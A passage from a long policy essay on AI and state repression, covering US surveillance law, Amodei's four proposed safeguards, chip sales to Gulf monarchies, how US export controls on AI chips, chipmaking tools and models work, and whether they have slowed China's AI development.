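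The law on video is more permissive, though unsettled. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Chicago allowed evidence from cameras that investigators had pointed at a man's house for about 18 months without a warrant. That year another appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used aircraft to record movements across most of the city. That court relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records. Courts have begun to treat a long record of someone's movements differently from a brief sighting in public, but they have not drawn a clear line for street cameras that recognise faces.

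The other gap is in commercial data. Phone apps collect people's locations and sell them to data brokers, who sell them on, sometimes to the government. *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled a phone company to hand over, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy similar data. In a report released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence acknowledged that the data on sale covers nearly everyone and is of a kind that agencies could once get only by targeting individuals. The House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

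Before AI, this data was somewhat less dangerous because analysts had no time to read most of it. A model could assemble a file on every person in the data. Anthropic refused partly because the phrase "all lawful uses" would have allowed this.

The US government has also used AI to look for disfavoured opinions, though not across the whole population. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the broader policy of arresting and deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. The victims of China's surveillance in Xinjiang have no comparable court to go to. But the US policy had been running for months before the ruling, and many people had presumably learned to keep quiet.

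### The four safeguards

In June 2026 Amodei proposed four safeguards for the United States and suggested that members of his coalition adopt similar ones. Parts of two of them are already law in some American states. No country is known to have enacted the other two.

| Safeguard | Nearest existing rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the government buying bulk personal data | Montana restricted such purchases by its own agencies in 2025 | Federal agencies and most other states |
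| Ban fully autonomous weapons at home | North Dakota has barred lethal weapons on police drones since 2015 | Other robots, and less lethal weapons such as tear gas |
| Make autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislation and senior officials | A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Any role for a court, and any protection if the Pentagon rewrites it |
| Give people facing government action AI as good as the government's | The EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI | Access to an AI adviser |

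The ban on buying data would be the easiest to enact. Montana has shown that legislators can write one, and the House has already passed a federal version, although a new bill would normally need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote. A ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons would also be fairly simple to define, and American police would give up little because they do not use them now. The Posse Comitatus Act already limits the use of the army for law enforcement, but it doesn't bind the police, and a president can get around it by invoking the Insurrection Act.

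Outside control over autonomous weapons is much harder. Amodei suggests giving a court or legal panel an "off switch", or training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. The switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and an enemy who captured it could disarm the country. Weapons trained to obey legitimate authority would have to identify who holds it, which is least clear during a disputed election or a coup, when the safeguard would matter most.

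The right to equal AI may be impossible to guarantee while intelligence agencies have access to secret models. A workable version might let prosecutors and regulators use a model against someone only if that person's lawyer could use it too.

The four safeguards also would not stop a government from putting face-recognising cameras on every street or using AI for mass propaganda, although Amodei's January essay called for a firm line against both mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but that duty is vague and would be harder to enforce than the specific safeguards. A rule on cameras would be a real sacrifice for other democracies too, since Beraja and colleagues found that mature democracies buy more surveillance AI per country than autocracies do.

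### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

American policy on chip sales also suggests what the government thinks the danger is. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI and several partners are building part of it with G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. These chips were among the most advanced then on sale.

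The department said the approvals depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements. Such requirements are mainly meant to keep the chips and their computing power away from China. The Emirates had also promised to invest in American data centres. The department's announcement included no condition on how either government treats its own people. Under American licensing rules, officials have had to consider human rights since 2020 when reviewing almost any controlled export. They may have done so privately in this case, but the licences are not public.

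Both governments have records of repression that would be relevant to a human rights test. The Emirates imprisoned the activist Ahmed Mansoor in 2017 for his posts on social media, after hackers had repeatedly tried to put spyware on his phone. Reuters found that former American intelligence officers had helped the Emirates spy on him and other critics. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at a British university, to 34 years in prison over her tweets. Later rulings shortened the sentence, and she was freed in 2025. G42 had links to ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times described in 2019 as a spying tool for the Emirati government. ToTok's founders denied this.

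There is a reasonable case for the sales. Neither monarchy is likely to dominate the world, so Amodei's military argument against supplying China applies to them only weakly. If American companies refused to sell, the Gulf states could buy more from Huawei. An American company that runs a data centre can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it could not do if a Chinese company ran the data centre. Both governments have also found and imprisoned critics without tens of thousands of advanced chips.

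But this argument is stronger for renting computing power than for selling chips to companies close to the rulers. It also doesn't explain why the United States didn't ask for a contract that barred the use of the chips for mass surveillance. The United States had enough influence to demand changes, since G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy Washington. But such a demand on Abu Dhabi would have been awkward, because a few months after the chip deal the Pentagon blacklisted an American company for insisting on a similar clause.

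Anthropic has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2025 Wired published a message from Amodei telling employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. Funds belonging to Qatar and Abu Dhabi have since invested in Anthropic. Taking a dictator's money is less dangerous than selling him chips, though it may make a company more reluctant to criticise him.

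If exporters sell chips according to alliance rather than conduct, the controls cannot reward better conduct. A government in Abu Dhabi learns that it should keep its distance from Beijing but may go on jailing dissidents, and Chinese officials see that closing the police platform in Xinjiang would not get them any chips. The controls might still achieve their military purpose, and could even do so more effectively, since partners with money and electricity strengthen the American side. But they would do little for a norm against repression, and policymakers should not count support for that norm among their benefits.

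Amodei's coalition would in principle avoid this, because countries would have to meet its standards before joining. But Pax Silica, the US initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI, admitted Qatar and the Emirates as trusted partners in January 2026. It will be hard to add a rule against repression now that the group includes monarchies that would have to break it or leave.

### Does hypocrisy matter?

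Governments accused of abuses often respond that their accusers commit abuses too. When American diplomats raised Xinjiang and Hong Kong at a meeting in Alaska in 2021, the Chinese official Yang Jiechi replied that the United States had deep human rights problems of its own and mentioned Black Lives Matter. The Pentagon dispute gives Chinese diplomats a much better reply, because they can now say that the American government punished a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would dispute that description, but it would need a longer explanation to do so.

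States that applied a norm inconsistently have still helped spread it. Britain was the leading slave-trading nation for much of the eighteenth century. It banned the trade in 1807 but kept slavery in its colonies until the 1830s. Other governments suspected that its campaign against foreign slave ships was a cover for naval power or for protecting its sugar planters. Britain continued the campaign through treaties, payments and sometimes force, and the Atlantic trade had largely ended by the late 1860s. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income each year for 60 years.

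The British case suggests that a state can promote a rule despite being inconsistent elsewhere, as long as it keeps that rule itself. Britain was a slave-owning empire, but it stopped its own ships from carrying slaves before it stopped anyone else's. The equivalent for the United States would be to ban mass AI surveillance of its own population before asking China to do the same. Its sales to the Gulf would still be embarrassing, but they would not directly contradict a rule about what each government may do at home.

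Criticizing other states can also lead a country to improve its own conduct. The historian Mary Dudziak describes in *Cold War Civil Rights* how Soviet propaganda about racism embarrassed American officials. In 1952, when the Supreme Court was considering whether to end school segregation, the Justice Department told it that discrimination was helping communist propaganda. Something similar could happen with AI if American leaders cared enough about foreign opinion. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore were less hopeful in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013). They argued that the United States had long benefited from promoting rules that it quietly broke. In their view, leaks such as Edward Snowden's disclosures about its surveillance were making this impossible, so it would have to behave better or promote the rules less.

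Chinese leaders would probably reject a ban on mass surveillance however well Americans behaved, because they rely on it. American consistency matters more for winning over undecided governments. Some of the governments that abstained in the UN vote on debating Xinjiang probably had economic or diplomatic reasons unrelated to American conduct. Others may be genuinely unsure whether a new norm would protect people or just give one group of powerful states another way to criticise its rivals. A US federal law against mass AI surveillance would give them better evidence than a promise from an AI company.

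## How do controls on chips and models work?

The United States already controls on its own which foreign buyers can get access to most of the world's advanced AI chips, whereas a norm against repression needs the consent of many governments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces most of the rules. It has changed them almost every year since 2022, most recently in November 2026. The Netherlands and Japan control many of the machines that make chips. Very few standing rules cover AI models.

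### The steps in an export decision

A company that wants to send AI chips abroad has to work through five questions.

1. *Does the control list cover the item?* The American list describes goods by their technical properties. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.
2. *Where is it going?* The strictest rules apply to Macau and to a set of countries under American arms embargoes, known as Country Group D:5. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of these, including China, Iran and North Korea. The Gulf monarchies are in a middle group that also needs licences. Most American allies do not.
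3. *Who will own and use it?* The seller checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List or works for a foreign military. It must also find out where the buyer's parent company is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever in the world it operates.
4. *Does an exception apply?* Some rules exempt certain kinds of buyer or product, often on condition that the seller reports the sale.
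5. *If the sale needs a licence, what is the default answer?* Officials may start from a presumption of approval, judge each case on its merits, or start from a presumption of denial, which an applicant can rarely overcome.

Much of the difficulty comes from ownership, because a subsidiary is legally a separate company and putting its parent on the Entity List does not automatically cover it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Two months later, during a trade truce with China, it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, with the option of suspending it for longer (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes how a report about a blacklisted Chinese server maker's American subsidiary complicated plans for a summit.

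American rules also apply to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a product made abroad can need an American licence if it is made using certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment depends on them. Every leading chip factory uses American tools and design software, so a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes can need a licence. The factory has a strong reason to comply because it could otherwise lose access to the tools, spare parts and software it needs to operate.

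### Measuring a chip

The control list measures a chip mainly by its *total processing performance*, or TPP:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation*

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips can usually perform twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many, so the TPP is about the same. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368.

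The main threshold in entry 3A090 is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have high performance per square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise get around the threshold by wiring many small chips together. Chips of moderate density face lighter requirements starting at a TPP of 2,400. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold, while the H20's is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

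However, TPP is a poor guide to how quickly a chip can run a finished language model. To write each word, or fragment of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its *memory bandwidth* is how fast it can do this. Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes and serves one user. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can go through the whole model about 57 times a second and write at most 57 fragments. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 48.

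The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can fetch the parameters once for all of them. It is also much better at reading, because a chip can process all the words of a document together. A surveillance system that read millions of private messages and gave a one-word verdict on each would therefore depend mostly on TPP, whereas a chatbot that wrote long answers would depend more on memory.

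The US Bureau of Industry and Security now uses both processing performance and memory bandwidth to decide which chips it may consider licensing for sale to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which combines the H100's computing power with larger and faster memory, is well below both limits.

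| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the list's thresholds, but Nvidia was told separately in 2025 to get a licence |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case, with conditions |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case, with conditions |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case, with conditions |
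| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The bureau seems to have set the limits to fit products already on sale. It names the MI325X as an example of a qualifying chip, and that chip's TPP is less than 1 percent below the limit.

### From the first controls to H200 sales

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the bureau dropped the data-exchange test and added the density measure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the changes as an attempt to close loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers.

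The Trump administration stopped sales of H20 chips to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). It had also inherited a much broader plan from President Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different rules for countries depending on how much Washington trusted them. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the bureau announced it would not enforce the plan.

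Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule sets these conditions, among others:

- The chips must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders.
- The computing power of the chips shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product.
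- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The exporter must list customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely.
- No military or military-intelligence user may have the chips or remote access to them.

That last condition is relevant to repression because American export law counts national police and government intelligence agencies as military users, so a Chinese police ministry should not be able to get H200s under license. But the condition does not clearly cover a private company that writes surveillance software for the police, unless the United States has put that company on the Entity List. The condition also depends on buyers telling the truth about their customers.

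TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States for testing before going to China. The US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on chips leaving for China would have been much harder to defend in court.

*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but that Beijing was restricting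 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. So for some Chinese companies, Beijing's restrictions may now be a bigger obstacle than American licensing.

A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales.

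### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, attributes this to advice the Bureau of Industry and Security gave in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results.

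The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gets around this by restricting where the chips themselves may go. It was issued on 16 November and took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Officials judge these applications case by case.

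Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they may be refused chips in future. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable".

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to do the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. The rule therefore leaves out small customers but should cover anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model quickly. AsiaOne reports that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, 13 times the threshold.

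The bureau adds up computing power across data centres that are linked to work as one. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. Splitting the work this way would seriously hamper training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would matter much less for running a finished one. The rule also appears not to cover chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the bureau direct authority over remote access.

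The rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. Because a Chinese company could otherwise design its own AI chip and pay TSMC to make it, factories must also presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which exports need a licence.

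Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences even if no Chinese customer is involved. The bureau considers these countries more likely than others to let chips be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sales are reported, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip rules. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips.

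| Sale | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to an internet company in Shenzhen | Licence needed, case by case |
| H200s to the same company's own data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| H200s to a French data centre that will rent 1,000 of them to that company | Licence needed, case by case |
| H200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence, but the sale must be reported |

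Treating Shenzhen and Malaysia differently is odd if the aim is to limit what a Chinese company can do with the chips. Officials may approve H200s for use in China, where American inspectors have the least access, but by default they refuse the same chips for the company's foreign subsidiary. The two rules come from different decisions. The January rule carried out Trump's agreement to sell H200s, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

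The bureau justifies the November rule on the grounds that rented chips could help foreign militaries and intelligence services with weapons design, cyberattacks and disinformation, among other things. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and shopping sites, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is reasonable for online shopping, but Amodei's main present-day example of AI propaganda is TikTok's recommendation algorithm. A rule meant to prevent mass propaganda would probably not have exempted social media so broadly.

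### Chip-making tools

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, so the United States has also restricted chipmaking tools. The October 2022 rules covered tools for advanced factories in China and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more tools and extended American control over tools made abroad. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. A Chinese company that makes a good processor still needs this memory to use it well.

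The United States cannot effectively control chip-making machines by itself. American companies lead in several kinds of machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material on silicon, but Japanese companies make many of these too. The most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. Its extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest circuits, and ASML has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse the next year under American pressure. Older deep ultraviolet machines can produce fairly advanced chips if a factory prints the same layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands has required them for the better deep ultraviolet machines since that September.

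Taiwan's main role is making the chips. TSMC follows American rules on which Chinese designs it may manufacture. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to its own list of companies that need a licence to buy sensitive Taiwanese goods.

Together these countries act like a supplier regime, although no treaty creates one. Russia can block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so these countries pass similar national rules. The United States rewards governments that adopt such rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a licence exception called "implemented export controls", which spares exporters an American licence for certain goods if their own country has adopted equivalent controls. Those governments still decide for themselves, and the United States gets much the same restrictions without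 having to impose them.

The arrangement is weakest where the allies disagree, for example over how many older machines ASML may sell to China and whether it may keep repairing those already there. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in 2026, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. That could close some gaps quickly, but the Dutch and Japanese governments might be less willing to cooperate on later controls if Washington forced these on them.

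### Controls on models

The United States has no general licensing rule for AI models. Biden's January 2025 plan would have created one for *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone needs to run a copy. It would have covered only the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights secret. The bureau never enforced this part either, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed it from the control list.

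The government can still restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic shut the models down for every customer, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

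This was a much broader use of export controls than usual. According to Wiley, the bureau has traditionally held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the person cannot download it. Anthropic's customers were using its models this way, without receiving the weights. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also complained that the order did not specify the security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The episode showed that a company may have to cut off its American customers to comply with a rule about foreigners.

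AI companies impose their own bans too. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its service in 2024. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve any company that is more than half owned by companies in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude, even if the customer operates elsewhere. Amodei has said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. A company can enforce such a ban without waiting for a licensing office, but it has to identify the customers it covers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

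None of these controls work once a developer publishes a model's weights. American export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can freely obtain, and nobody can recall a file after thousands of people have copied it. Many of the most capable published models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which do not need an American licence to release them. Running one takes modest hardware. DeepSeek-R1 takes up roughly 670 gigabytes, which fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H20 chips. A police force could run the model on that server without any company knowing how it was being used.

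The January 2026 rule does include one condition meant to control what happens to weights. If a Chinese buyer of H200s also rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its models, so the condition, read literally, would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. The bureau would probably struggle to prove which chips Alibaba had used.

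## Have the controls worked, and do they limit repression?

American controls have left China with much less computing power than the United States, and they have probably helped keep its best models several months behind. They are unlikely to have prevented much surveillance, because a program that read everything a billion people said and wrote would need only a small share of the AI chips China already has.

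### The gap in compute

Analysts usually compare chips in *H100-equivalents*. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. This leaves out memory and software, and because Nvidia's software is more mature, it probably overstates the relative performance of Chinese chips.

Outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips China has. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, does this for one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. The analysis began with satellite images of the roofs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many a building can run. The cooling units on four buildings could support about 286 megawatts of computing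 equipment, and signs such as moving fans suggested that three of the four were already operating.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips it could have installed. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

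China doesn't have enough chips to make up for smaller sites by building more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chip output still depends heavily on foreign parts. Its best chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips would have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half would use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, also cannot buy the machines it needs to print denser circuits. This is the best evidence that the controls work,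 because it links specific shortages to goods that exporters withhold.

The controls explain only part of the gap, since Chinese companies also spend less. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. By those two estimates, Chinese companies would get about a sixth as much compute, mostly because they spend less.

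But companies may be spending less partly because they cannot buy what they want. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem", and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also used American chips that Huawei's figures don't include. Experts thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of them into China, according to the October 2025 New York Times investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Smuggling has continued since then. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with running a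 $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports.

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that allegedly helped China obtain $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, but keeping them abroad and renting them to Chinese customers may not have broken any rule at the time. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. Nvidia said its own checks had found no sign of diversion.

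EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

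Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The listing then stalled for months, until a scandal broke over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive. If these reports are right, officials hesitated to act against a suspect they had already identified, and better chip tracking would not have fixed that.

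Renting compute may matter more than smuggling chips, though nobody knows by how much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using 670,000 to 9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud companies own, after accounting for what American AI developers rent. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the South China Morning Post put the figure at 1 million for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even 1 million would be more than Huawei's entire output for the year. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule on remote access, which could remove much of this supply if officials enforce it.

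### How far behind are Chinese models?

The lag between American and Chinese models is usually measured as the number of months between an American model first reaching a given level on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the lag at six to nine months in November 2026 and said the United States had roughly seven times as much compute. Brookings puts the lag at several months or more.

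Other measures make the race look closer. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a Stanford finding that Anthropic's best model led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7 percent. China could still be several months behind, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close. Tests also become less informative when every leading model does well on them, and they cover only models that companies have let outsiders use.

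China can be only months behind the United States with a sixth or a seventh of the compute, partly because neither country uses all its chips for one model. A company can train a strong model with a modest share of the national total and still lack the chips to serve many customers or run many experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this point when it predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept a large advantage in compute.

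Another reason is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the developer worked examples of good reasoning or programming without paying to discover how to produce them, as the strong model's owner did.

Chip rules cannot stop distillation, because only text crosses the border. Ten million answers of a thousand words each would take about 60 gigabytes, less than many phones can store. Only the company that runs the strong model can see the questions, and it has to tell a rival's requests from ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a rival might disguise its requests by sending them through such accounts.

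Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, helps a follower more than a leader. The new model mostly learns what the other can already do, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. Distillation could therefore let Chinese companies follow a few months behind American ones for as long as the American companies offer their best models to the public.

In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at almost the same time. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, thinks the American lead could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. If Chinese models instead keep pace through 2027 despite all three measures, compute and distillation probably mattered less than supporters of the controls believe.

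### Do the controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but his argument still needs an answer. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience.

Recent events partly support this. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. The company had already used it to serve many customers. According to DeepSeek's figures in Science and Technology Daily (2026), the system typically began to answer in about 0.28 seconds, even though the average request was as long as a book. Earlier,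 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had found that DeepSeek served most of its output on Western chips and that using Huawei's had delayed the training of its next model.

Huawei can run a finished model more easily than it can train a new one, but the two uses compete for the same hardware. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, told Science and Technology Daily that moving everyday work to domestic chips could free better chips for developing the next generation of models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips have begun to power some training.

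Epoch nonetheless expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that US exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale might slow Huawei's growth, but China would have far more computing power in the meantime.

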